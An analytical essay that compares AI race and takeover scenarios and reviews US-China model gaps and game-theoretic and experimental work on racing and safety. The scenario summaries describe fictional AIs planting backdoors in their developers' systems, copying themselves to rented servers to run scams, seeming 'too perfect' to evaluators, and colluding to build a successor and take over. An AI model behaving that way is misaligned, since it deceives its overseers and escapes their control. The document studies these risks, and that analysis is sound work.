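"Diplomacy" describes a race that only partly halts after an unmistakable warning of misalignment. A model called Nova hides backdoors in its developer's systems while helping to secure them. Months later, a user tells it to make quick money trading cryptocurrency, and it uses a backdoor to copy itself to rented servers, where it makes about $140,000 from scams before the company and the US military shut it down. The President asks American companies to pause new deployments, and governments pool money for alignment research, but capabilities research soon resumes. In 2029 the United States and China agree to stop releasing more capable models to the public, but they leave internal development alone because neither will risk falling behind. In the good ending, researchers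 learn to detect deception and solve the problem of scheming within about a year. In the bad one, alignment lags and both countries loosen the agreement in 2031 to gain a scientific edge.

Özcan and colleagues' takeover scenario, "Take-off", assumes that a race overrides safety, so any delay that might give a rival a six-month advantage is unacceptable. A small team at the leading company, FrontierAI, becomes uneasy because the company's models behave too perfectly, as if they had learned what evaluators want to see. Executives dismiss the concern. People who raise it get poor performance reviews or wait longer for security clearances, and a sophisticated smear campaign targets a whistleblower. Unlike in *AI 2027*, nobody holds a formal vote on whether to continue. This is arguably more realistic, since a company can continue by making sure the question never reaches a meeting.

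FrontierAI and its Chinese competitor UnboundAI then release superintelligent agents, and companies that use them outpace those that do not. Terrorists use an unguarded UnboundAI model to make a virus, and intelligence agencies barely prevent an outbreak. The public is furious, but a few months later AI systems run whole organisations while humans approve their recommendations. The AIs gain power because people keep handing it to them despite the near miss, not through the attack itself.

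After that the endings diverge. In "Loss of Control", most advanced AIs turn out to have been misaligned, each in its own way. In 2032 drones kill dozens of leaders, and the AIs build a common successor that pursues a weighted compromise between their goals. Some of the older AIs still care about humans, so the successor leaves them comfortable enclaves that together are the size of North America. In "The Cognitive Revolution", the same race and the same ignored suspicions lead to prosperity, because the AIs remain mostly well disposed towards people. Even in this ending, it is doubtful that humans could take back control if they wanted to.

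### AI 2040: a plan to end the race

*AI 2027* was criticised for describing a disaster without a remedy that its team was willing to recommend. *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, is the team's response. Four of *Plan A*'s six authors, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and Romeo Dean, also worked on *AI 2027*. AI Futures Project recommends the deal itself but presents what happens afterwards as a prediction.

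In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race. They make all AI research public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Each country also accepts that the others could destroy its computing power. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the purpose as letting both countries take the time they need without worrying that the other is cutting corners. Openness is supposed to make cheating visible, though it normally makes a race closer because everyone can copy the leader. It only works here if the agreement has already removed most of the reward for getting ahead.

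AI Futures Project compares Plan A with four alternatives, B, C, D and S, which represent the main ways America could respond or fail to respond. Ryan Greenblatt, another co-author, had used the letters A to D for different levels of political will in a 2025 essay, *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*. In the essay, Plan A requires a strong international agreement. In Plan B the US government supports caution without such an agreement, in Plan C the leading company uses its lead to work on safety, and in Plan D the company makes little effort and a few concerned employees do what they can.

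The team does not expect the winner of the race to have much of a lead, or to slow down voluntarily to reduce the risk of extinction. If so, a plan cannot rely much on the leading company's caution. The team guesses that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind understand the danger and continue anyway, perhaps because each would rather have the power than let a rival have it. Aligned AI would not solve this, since a tiny group or even one person could then control the only army of superintelligences.

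Plan S would go further and stop AI progress. In a discussion of *What's the plan for Plan A legislation*, one participant favoured it because politics was already moving in that direction, and because it seemed abhorrent to hand over to AI in little more than a decade. The main reply was that a ban on all progress could not last for millennia, and the world would face the same choice again when the ban collapsed. This is a fair objection to a permanent ban, but Plan A is also temporary, and a longer delay might still be worthwhile.

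A reader of AI Futures Project's launch post raised a different problem with Plan A, which requires the government to make a deal with China and still leave AI in private hands. The reader argued that a government that believed superintelligence was dangerous enough to need such a deal would probably take over the AI companies, and one that did not believe this would have no reason to negotiate.

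### Which premises the scenarios need

The stories here that end in an AI takeover share only one part of the five premises, a misaligned system that hides its goals well. The Sable story doesn't need close rivals, a cut in safety, a warning or a decision to ignore it. Veld's scenario has no decision to continue, at least in America, and relies little on cuts to safety. "Loss of Control" has all five premises, although its AIs gain power more through competition between companies than through conflict between states.

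The writers also borrow from one another, so a recurring plot is weak evidence that events would go that way. In *AI 2027*, in Veld's scenario and in "Loss of Control", misaligned AIs with different goals make a bargain and build a new AI to carry it out. Veld says he took the idea from *AI 2027* and ran into problems with the other endings he tried. The Centre for Future Generations got informal feedback from existing scenario projects, including *AI 2027*, while writing its own scenario.

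| Scenario | Size of lead | Who decides | Warning signs | Conflict or misuse | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Two months over China | Company and government committee | Several, all inconclusive | Arms build-up gives the AIs weapons and factories | Extinction in 2030 |
| *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* | One month over US rivals | US President | Hospital deaths, leaked memo, ambiguous cross-tests | Theft, crime and fear of America spread Agent-4 | Humans keep Earth and a quarter of space |
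| Sable, as quoted by AI in Context | Plays little part | Nobody faces the choice | The alarm fails | Sable hacks its own developer | Global pandemic and AI takeover |
| Özcan and colleagues, "Loss of Control" | Months | Company executives | Models seem too perfect | Bioterrorism nearly succeeds | AI takeover, with humans in enclaves |
| Özcan and colleagues, "Hot War" | China catches up, then slips behind | The two governments | None of a rogue AI | War over Taiwan | Brink of nuclear war |
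| Özcan and colleagues, "Diplomacy" | Never the main issue | The two governments | Nova copies itself and runs scams | A user's request sets Nova off | Licensed AI or a fraying pause |
| AI Futures Project, *AI 2040* | Small without a deal; many companies catch up under it | US and Chinese governments | Authors want a deal soon, without waiting for proof | Threat of destroying computing power backs the deal | Superintelligence delayed to 2040 |

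## Whether the United States and China are in the race the scenarios assume

The scenarios assume that the rivals are close and fear losing. For the United States and China, this means that their AI systems are close in capability, that both countries are trying to build superintelligence, and that each believes it would lose control of its own future if it came second. There is good evidence that the systems are fairly close. The other two claims are more doubtful, particularly for China.

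### The gap between American and Chinese models

From 2023 until at least the end of 2025, American companies developed every model at the frontier of AI. The best Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index. In May 2026 CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, estimated that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the leading American models. It was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested.

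Two months later the Chinese start-up Moonshot announced Kimi K3, and the gap looked smaller. K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, or building the parts of a website or app that users see. In a broader ranking it finished ahead of Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 but Fable 5 on only 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* by the newsletter writer scaling01 (2026).

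The Decoder reported that K3 was well behind the American models at hacking, though CAISI based its figure for K3 on a single benchmark of 41 tasks. The Decoder also cited an estimate by Britain's AI safety institute that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025.

Some reports give the gap as a percentage, which makes it sound smaller. Stanford's 2026 AI Index called the gap "effectively closed", and Business Today (2026) quotes the index's finding that Anthropic's best model led by 2.7% in March. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference at about 3% in October. These percentages are differences in test scores, and a few points can represent a week's work or a year's, depending on the test.

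All these comparisons also leave out models that companies have not released to the public, and the lead that *AI 2027* describes is in those models. In April 2026, for instance, Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners. The true gap may therefore be larger than the published one, although Chinese companies have also begun to hold back their best models.

A gap of four to eight months is longer than the two-month lead OpenBrain has when its committee votes. *Why America Wins*, the AI Futures Project's defense of how its scenario treats China, gives a similar range of three to six months through 2028. But the lead could shrink or grow once AI speeds up research. If research went ten times as fast in both countries, a follower could cover seven months of today's progress in about three weeks. If only the leader sped up, its lead would grow. So we can't infer from the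 present gap how much time a leader would have when it faced a decision like the committee's.

### Chips, and what happens if the leader stops

The United States leads China by much more in computing power than in models. The AI Futures Project estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China had about 15%. If chips matter as much as the team believes, it is puzzling that China's models are only months behind.

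Its explanation is that American chips are divided among several companies. Google, the American company with the most computing power, had about 15% of the world total, and OpenAI had 5–10%. The Chinese company DeepSeek had barely 1%. In the scenario, China makes up for much of its disadvantage by pooling most of its chips in one national project.

China does not seem to have a national AI project, but its developers have stayed close to those in the United States. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026), from late November, describes a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese companies. One of them, Z.ai, listed its shares in Hong Kong in January and plans to raise more money in Shanghai, according to CAISI.

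*2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American AI company Anthropic, attributes the narrowing gap between American and Chinese models partly to Chinese companies' talent and partly to two workarounds. The first is smuggling in American chips or renting them in overseas datacentres. The second is *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Anthropic says Chinese companies collect those outputs through thousands of fraudulent accounts. US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, though analysts told Osmonbekov (*Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening*, 2026) that this was not the only reason the gap was narrowing.

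How much a follower relies on distillation matters to the plot because OpenBrain's leaders assume that DeepCent would soon pass them if they stopped. A company that keeps up partly by distilling the leader's models would also slow down if the leader stopped releasing them, so a seven-month lead might last much longer than seven months. DeepCent is in a stronger position than such a company because it has a stolen model and a national supply of chips.

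US export controls had covered the sale of chips but not remote access to them, and Alibaba and ByteDance were reportedly training their flagship models in Southeast Asia. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department extended the restrictions to advanced chips in overseas datacentres where Chinese companies can rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that week that Nvidia's second-tier chip, the H200, was still the best one China could buy with a licence.

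Tighter controls may not widen the gap by much. Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that chip controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind, a month more than CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4.

### Whether China is trying to build superintelligence

Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under President Biden, doubts that the United States and China are running the same race. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), he argues that they compete in several areas, including the best models, chips and datacentres, global standards, and the use of AI in robots, factories and weapons. A lead in one does not automatically bring a lead in another. He expects an "asymmetric" world in which American companies provide the most advanced services while Chinese ones spread slightly weaker,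 cheaper AI around the world and build it into machines.

Chinese policy fits this description fairly well. The AI Plus plan, which China's State Council issued in August 2025, aims for over 70% adoption of smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and has no target for superintelligence. JPMorganChase's research unit likewise describes China as betting on adoption and physical systems and the United States as betting on the most capable models.

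Spending supports the same conclusion. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. The China analyst Kyle Chan, who gave these figures to a congressional committee in April, said the United States would have the decisive advantage if the competition depended only on computing power and a race to AGI. China therefore has a good reason to compete on something else.

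Chinese companies' goals are more ambitious than the state's plan. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that his company's goal is AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI would only be a step towards superintelligence. Both men may be speaking partly to investors and recruits, but their companies' models are near the frontier.

This weakens Kahl's argument as an objection to the scenarios. An American company deciding whether to stop would worry about what Moonshot or DeepSeek might build, and the State Council's adoption targets would not reassure it much. The argument is more useful for diplomacy, because a government that mainly wants AI in its factories gives up less by agreeing to limit the most advanced models. A deal should therefore be easier than the scenarios suggest.

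### What each side fears

Anthropic's paper clearly expresses the fear of losing the race. It describes two versions of 2028. In one, the US government has tightened chip controls and curbed distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and democracies have "breathing room" to set the rules. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind. The Chinese military has better cyberweapons, cheap Chinese AI has spread through poorer countries, and authoritarian governments use AI for repression on a scale that would once have needed far more human enforcers.

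In neither version does an AI system act against its makers. Anthropic does worry about safety, and argues that a close race would push companies to release models without prudent checks and make governments reluctant to regulate. But its remedy is a longer lead, and the paper does not ask American companies to spend any of that lead on going slower. (Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, did announce a slowdown four months later.)

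AI Futures Project recommends much the same chip policy for a different reason. The team is most worried about misalignment and would prefer both countries to stop racing. Failing that, it thinks strict enforcement could give the United States a strong lead that lasts until 2035 or beyond, instead of a slight lead in 2027 that shrinks to almost nothing by 2030. It says small differences in enforcement could determine whether the United States or China totally dominates the future. Someone who accepts that will find it very hard to stop racing, even if they also accept that the AI may be misaligned.

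Both arguments for a longer lead assume that a leader with more time will use it well. President Trump's remarks in September 2026 are evidence against this. He told reporters, "Whoever wins with AI wins" (ABC News, *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026). On 26 September he refused to slow down or combine efforts with China, and gave the size of the lead as his reason: "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot" (ChinaTechNews, *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). His reasoning is similar to OpenBrain's "Why stop when we are winning?"

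It is harder to know what Chinese leaders fear. Anthropic says that Chinese military strategists see AI as a way to catch up with and eventually surpass the American armed forces, and President Xi made looser chip controls one of his main requests in September. But Bessent said in November that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chips, which he thought were many years behind. A government that believed the next two years would decide its future would presumably buy every good chip it could. China seems to be preparing for a longer contest, although its companies' use of smuggled and rented chips shows they are in more of a hurry.

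### Talks between the two governments

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. Before the Washington summit, Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York for what China's commerce ministry called the countries' first dialogue on AI. Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). Xi, standing beside Trump at the White House, said that AI must always remain under human control. Trump had posted that morning that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", and that China agreed.

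The summit produced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither side explained what would count as an incident. The two governments also agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for the technology as a whole, so when either now says it is interested in superintelligence, it may just mean AI in general.

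At the start of October, Trump again rejected calls to work with China on AI safety. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that he instead announced a voluntary accord among the leaders of six American technology companies.

In Shenzhen the two presidents agreed on what Trump called "minimum guardrails", but he said they "didn't get into the definition". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also quotes him promising that day not to allow strong regulation. According to Bessent, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. If the two countries kept to this, it would prevent the step in *AI 2027* where the generals take humans out of the loop, but not the earlier decision to keep using Agent-4.

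The talks show that both governments recognize some shared danger and will make narrow agreements about it. So far they have not agreed to anything that would let an American company stop without worrying about a Chinese competitor.

### Does talk of a race create one?

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talking about AI as a race could be dangerous even if no race existed, because it could make cooperation harder and encourage developers to cut corners on safety. An article in Foreign Affairs (2019) went further and argued that the real danger for each country was the perception of a race, rather than falling behind, because that perception would prompt everyone to rush out unsafe systems.

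Later critics add that some people benefit from the idea of a race. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* argues that AI companies present Chinese AI as a threat partly to avoid regulation at home. Anthropic has an obvious interest here, since chip controls and action against distillation would hurt competitors, though its claims about China could still be true. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, contend that the contest isn't a race and isn't worth pursuing. They point out that President Trump cancelled President Biden's safety reporting rules at the start of his term and six months later published a plan for "winning the race" that called for removing barriers to innovation.

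The writer Dan Wang, whom the Lowy Institute quotes, doubts that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive advantage and sees no clear end point to the race. If he is right, the country in the lead could stop, because coming second would be unpleasant but not disastrous.

The natural reply is that the United States and China are rivals whatever people call it. They already compete over chips, weapons and markets, and dropping the word "race" would not make Moonshot's models less capable. Anthropic, for example, objects to the word in its paper because it suggests a finish line, but still recommends a lead of up to two years.

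This reply shows that there is competition, but the scenarios also depend on people believing that winning justifies extra risk. Talk of a race can spread that belief, but the critics have not shown that more careful language would now undo it. American officials would still see Chinese models a few months behind, and many would reach the same conclusion without being told that it was a race.

### A race without China

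The plot might work without China. Gul counts three American companies at the frontier, and Lifland, as noted earlier, now thinks a close race between companies is more likely than the single leader in *AI 2027*. A company that paused for six months could lose customers, investors and perhaps its best researchers to the other two. Its leaders might also distrust their American competitors enough to think that losing to them would be dangerous. These pressures would be enough to make a company keep using a system it suspected of being misaligned.

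But American companies share a government that could order all of them to stop at once, and no authority could do the same to the United States and China. Rivalry between companies also gives an AI fewer routes to power. It could lead firms to hand over their management and research to AI, as in the Centre for Future Generations' "Loss of Control", but it would not by itself give generals a reason to hand over weapons.

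China therefore matters even if its companies are too far behind to overtake anyone soon, because it gives Washington a reason to let American companies race each other. In September Trump said that people who wanted to put the brakes on AI wanted to "stop our progress, because we're leading China by a lot".

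## Whether a narrow lead makes developers cut safety: models and experiments

A close rival matters to the argument only if it changes how a developer treats safety. *AI 2027* asserts that it does but offers little support. Economists and political scientists have modelled the question mathematically, and researchers have run a simple race as a game, first with paid volunteers and then with language models. This work helps to show when and why a narrow lead would be dangerous, though it doesn't show what AI companies do in practice.

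Developers can cut safety by skipping precautions, such as tests and safeguards, or by building more capable systems faster than safety research can make them safe. The older models are mostly about precautions, and those from 2026 are mostly about speed.

### How a runner-up makes the leader take risks

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a model that later papers often build on. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level builds AI first. The probability that its AI works equals its safety level, and if the AI doesn't work, it causes a disaster.

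Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by D. The leader chooses a safety level s. To overtake it, the runner-up has to choose a safety level just below s − D. It would then win, and its AI would work with a probability of about s − D, so that is its expected payoff. If the runner-up accepts second place, the leader's AI works with probability s, which is worth (1 − e)s to the runner-up. It therefore accepts second place as long as

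(1 − e)s ≥ s − D, or more simply, s ≤ D/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing, so it chooses a safety level of D/e, capped at 1. This matches the formula Armstrong and colleagues give. If the leader were any more careful, the runner-up would cut its precautions and take first place, and the leader would then do better by cutting its own to regain the lead.

The lead and the safety level are measured in the same units, so a lead of 0.2 equals a fifth of what a team would gain by dropping every precaution. With e = 1, a leader with that lead chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. With e = 0.5, it chooses 0.4, and the chance falls to 60%. With e at 0.2 or below, the same lead is enough for the leader to choose total safety.

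In this version of the model, the leader always wins. The runner-up still makes the race dangerous, because the leader has to take enough risks to deter it from trying to overtake. This is a clear case of the second premise, but it also shows that the danger depends on how large the lead is compared with the time that precautions take, and on how much each team would hate to lose.

The model also assumes that a team taking every precaution runs no risk, which would be false if nobody yet knew how to align a very capable system.

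### Whether it is dangerous to know how close a rival is

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information about capabilities makes the race in their model more dangerous. For two teams with e = 1 and capabilities between 0 and 3, their formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows even its own capability. The average risk is 15% if each team knows only its own capability, and 30% if both capabilities are public.

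A team that knows nothing cannot tell whether cutting corners would change the result, so it has less reason to do so. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, but a weak team wins only when its rival is weak too. When everything is public, two strong teams will also take risks if they happen to be close. (There are exceptions. When enmity is low and capability matters little, public information can be safer than private information.)

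Much of this depends on assuming that the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) let luck affect the outcome. Their model has two states and a number for the race's decisiveness, which is how much a small advantage improves a state's chance of winning. If decisiveness is 6, for example, a state ahead by 0.2 after allowing for precautions wins about 77% of the time. As decisiveness goes to infinity, the result approaches that of the 2013 model.

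In the version by Emery-Xu and colleagues, states that learn about a rival may discover that they are close and cut safety drastically. Or they may discover that they are far apart, in which case both can be more careful, because the laggard has little hope of winning and the leader has little to fear. Public information is the more dangerous kind only if the race is highly decisive. In the example they plot, with enmity at 0.9, it becomes more dangerous when decisiveness reaches about 6.

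They illustrate the benefit of information with the missile race of the 1950s. Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, so the United States built missiles quickly. By the time it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Better information would have removed much of the reason to hurry.

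OpenBrain knows that DeepCent is close, which is the worse kind of information for safety. The same model would predict more caution if OpenBrain had learned that DeepCent was two years behind.

### When the laggard is the dangerous one

In the models described so far, each developer makes a single choice. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) follows two states over many periods as each gradually learns more about a technology. In each period, a state can use the technology, use a weaker version that it already understands fairly well, or wait until it understands the full technology better. A disaster is worse for both states than losing the race.

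If enmity is moderate, or the laggard has little chance of winning even by cutting corners, the laggard waits, and the race becomes more dangerous only if the laggard catches up. But a laggard that is fairly capable and strongly dislikes its rival will gamble on an immature version of the technology, because it expects to lose otherwise. Catching up then lowers the risk of disaster, since the laggard no longer needs to gamble. Stafford and colleagues compare this to runners near the end of a race. Someone far behind gives up, and runners who are level have a fair chance without cheating, but someone slightly behind may be tempted to take a shortcut.

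Either a tie or a very wide lead can be safer than a narrow lead. If the laggard gambles, the leader may gamble too, by using its own technology early to win before the laggard causes a disaster.

Stafford and colleagues also find that safer technology can lead to more disasters. One of their examples sets enmity at 0.3 and uses the safest equilibrium. (An equilibrium is a set of choices that neither side could improve on by changing only its own.) If using the most advanced version of the technology available carries a risk of more than about 20%, neither side uses it while one of them is ahead. If safety research lowers that risk to 16%, both sides use it at every stage, and the total chance of disaster rises. Further safety improvements then reduce the total. A partly successful alignment method might also raise the total risk if it gave both sides just enough confidence to go ahead.

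### When both developers would rather slow down

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) are more optimistic about restraint. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, they ask whether two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to. The paper dates from September 2026, the month Anthropic's chief executive called for pacing.

Each firm can change its speed at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which might stand for the state of alignment research, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold, but when it is above, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. The risk does not fall as that firm's lead over the threshold grows, and it may rise. It also continues during a pause, until the threshold catches up, because the dangerous system still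 exists.

A firm's profits grow at rate a as its own capability increases and shrink at rate b as its rival's does, with a greater than b. If both firms start at the threshold and race instead of pacing, each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(a − b), but each also faces a risk of disaster h per unit of time, assumed constant for simplicity. Pacing is better for both if h is greater than (1 − g)(a − b).

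Now suppose the rival will race whatever happens. A leader that slows down then loses more, (1 − g)a, because the rival's progress continues to reduce the leader's profits. Racing is therefore the best reply unless h is greater than (1 − g)a.

This gives three ranges:

- **Below (1 − g)(a − b)**, racing is an equilibrium, and firms that start level with the threshold cannot sustain pacing.
- **Between the two values**, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
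- **Above (1 − g)a**, pacing is an equilibrium, and racing at all times is not.

With a = 2, b = 1 and g = 0.5, the dividing lines are at 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case in which the risk, converted to an equivalent constant rate, is 0.9. One firm has a small lead and is level with the safety threshold. With the risk fixed, the leader's decision depends entirely on what it expects its rival to do. If the rival is willing to pace after catching up, the leader slows down and both stay safe from then on. If the rival will keep racing, slowing down until the rival catches up would leave the leader with about 1.5% less than racing would.

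So a narrow lead does not force even a selfish firm to race. A leader may let its rival catch up if the leader is not too far above the safety threshold. If it is far above, waiting for safety research takes so long that the leader prefers to keep racing and accept the risk. OpenBrain is arguably in that position by the time it has Agent-4, so the best time to agree on pacing would have been much earlier.

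Fudenberg and Koh's model is also hard to apply to *AI 2027*. The firms in the model know where the safety threshold is and how dangerous it is to cross it, whereas OpenBrain's committee is divided on this question. If a firm thinks the risk is in the lowest range, it will race, even if the true risk is high enough to make pacing the better choice for everyone. Besides excusing a decision to continue, inconclusive warning signs can therefore prevent cooperation between firms that would cooperate if they agreed on the danger.

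### Why hidden progress makes slowing down harder

In the basic version of Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm sees immediately if the other speeds up. They also add a delay, so that a new system earns money, creates risk and becomes visible to the rival only when its developer deploys it. A firm that has promised to pace can race in secret during the delay. With g = 0.5 and a six-month delay, it gains three months' worth of full-speed progress before its rival notices. The rival may then start racing too but cannot undo the lead.

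The threat of a race deters each firm from breaking its promise, but a long delay weakens that threat. Pacing fails if the risk is low enough and works if it is high enough, regardless of the delay. In part of the middle range, pacing works only if the delay is short enough.

This is a good reason to worry about internal deployment, apart from the danger of the hidden systems themselves. If a rule covers only public releases, developers have to guess what their rivals are running internally. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators such as METR could work inside the companies and report on unreleased systems. The value of such reports qualifies the earlier finding that information is dangerous. Knowing that a rival is close may make a developer reckless in a race that nobody can stop, but developers who are trying to slow down together need to know that the others have kept their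 word.

### Why a shared catastrophe might deter nobody

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the prospect of a catastrophe, however large, would not deter two countries racing to build AGI, because the catastrophe would harm both equally. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which they deploy despite an expected loss.

To illustrate the argument, suppose that deploying AGI costs 1 and has a 50% chance of being safe. If it is safe, the first country to deploy it gets a prize worth 50 and the other gets nothing. If it is not, both lose 100. A country that deploys first can expect 25 − 50 − 1 = −26, while a country that lets its rival deploy can expect −50. Going first is better by 24, even though both options have a large expected loss.

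If the loss from a catastrophe is 1,000 instead of 100, the figures become −476 and −500. Going first is still better by 24, because the loss appears in both figures and cancels out. Only the probability of catastrophe affects the choice, since it changes the chance of collecting the prize.

The example leaves out the case where neither country deploys, which would be worth 0, far better than −26 or −50. Tan omits it deliberately, arguing that a country already in a race has to take its rival's acceleration for granted. Tan notes that Abraham, Kavner and Moon found in a 2025 model that two countries can sustain restraint if the harm from misalignment would exceed the gain from going first. The countries in their model choose whether to race before the race begins.

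Tan's result differs from Fudenberg and Koh's because of the same assumption. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends on the leader's own system, so the leader makes everyone safer by slowing down, at least until the rival catches up. The rival can also respond by slowing down. In Tan's model, a single irreversible deployment happens whether or not a given country holds back, and it is equally dangerous whichever country is responsible. Holding back therefore protects nobody, and the catastrophe cancels out of each country's decision however the two divide the prize. Tan also assumes that the winner takes nearly everything, which is why going first is so attractive. If the countries split the prize equally, neither would have any reason to bear the cost of going first.

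Tan's assumption fits the October vote in *AI 2027* fairly well, because the executives who want to continue believe that DeepCent will carry on whatever they do. It fits November less well, because OpenBrain's leaders then argue against a joint pause, the option that the model excludes.

Tan adds that the race gets worse if each side thinks it is the more careful one, though at least one of them must be wrong. If a country in the example believes that its own AGI has a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's only 40%, going first reduces its expected loss from catastrophe by 10 if a catastrophe would be a loss of 100, and by 100 if it would be a loss of 1,000. The more the country fears a catastrophe, the more it wants to go first. This reasoning could lead people who care a great deal about safety to speed up, and Tan sees it in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

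### How large the effect could be

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates the losses caused by a race between AI companies. In the model, three identical companies go through a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. A catastrophe caused by any of them destroys the business of all three.

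Racing companies have two reasons to go faster than they would under a common rule. First, arriving early improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize but doesn't enlarge the total prize. Second, each company considers the harm a catastrophe would do to its own business but not to its rivals'. Gan calculates what would happen without each of these reasons.

| Conditions | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
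|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Race in which each company bears the full cost of the risk it adds | 3.1% | About 37 months | 33% |
| Race with no reward for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that adds at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The prize accounts for 91% of the difference between a race and a common rule if Gan removes the prize first, but only 39% if Gan removes the other cause first. The average of the two is 65%, which falls to 44% if a full-speed race carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%.

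These are not estimates of how dangerous the real race is. The 18 months and the 75% come from an example by the AI Futures Project, so they cannot independently support that team's scenarios. Gan also assumes that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability, then sets the strength of the competition for the prize to produce that share. The calculation shows that concern for profit and a shared risk would not by themselves make companies race this fast, and that they would need a strong reason to want to be first. Because the three companies are identical, the results are about rivalry in general and not about a narrow lead.

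Requiring more safety work has a limited benefit. The companies in the table use 5% of their computing power for safety. If a rule raises this to 25%, they respond by using all the rest for capability, and the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75% to about 54%. Stafford and colleagues found a similar reaction, which in some of their cases was strong enough to make things worse. Gan also concludes that the voluntary accord six American technology companies signed in September 2026 would not slow the race, because it includes safety audits but doesn't limit speed.

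### What people did in a simulated race

Models show what perfectly calculating players would do. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) ran a similar race with people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 participants online and analysed the decisions of 338. Most of the others timed out or failed a test of the rules.

The participants played in pairs, each in the role of a company. In every round, each player chose between Safe, which moved them forward by 1 step, and Unsafe, which moved them forward by 1.5. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 point, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2.

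Unsafe was therefore better in any single round, but choosing it increased the risk of a setback, in which the winner, or both players in a tie, lost everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was proportional to the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

Participants chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% (56.4% of the time) as when it was 60% (55.8%), although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted before the experiment that people would play more safely at 90%. In the 10% group, which the researchers added later, participants chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time, a small to moderate difference from the other two groups (0.32 to 0.34 standard deviations). Participants' general willingness to gamble, which the researchers measured separately, did not predict their choices.

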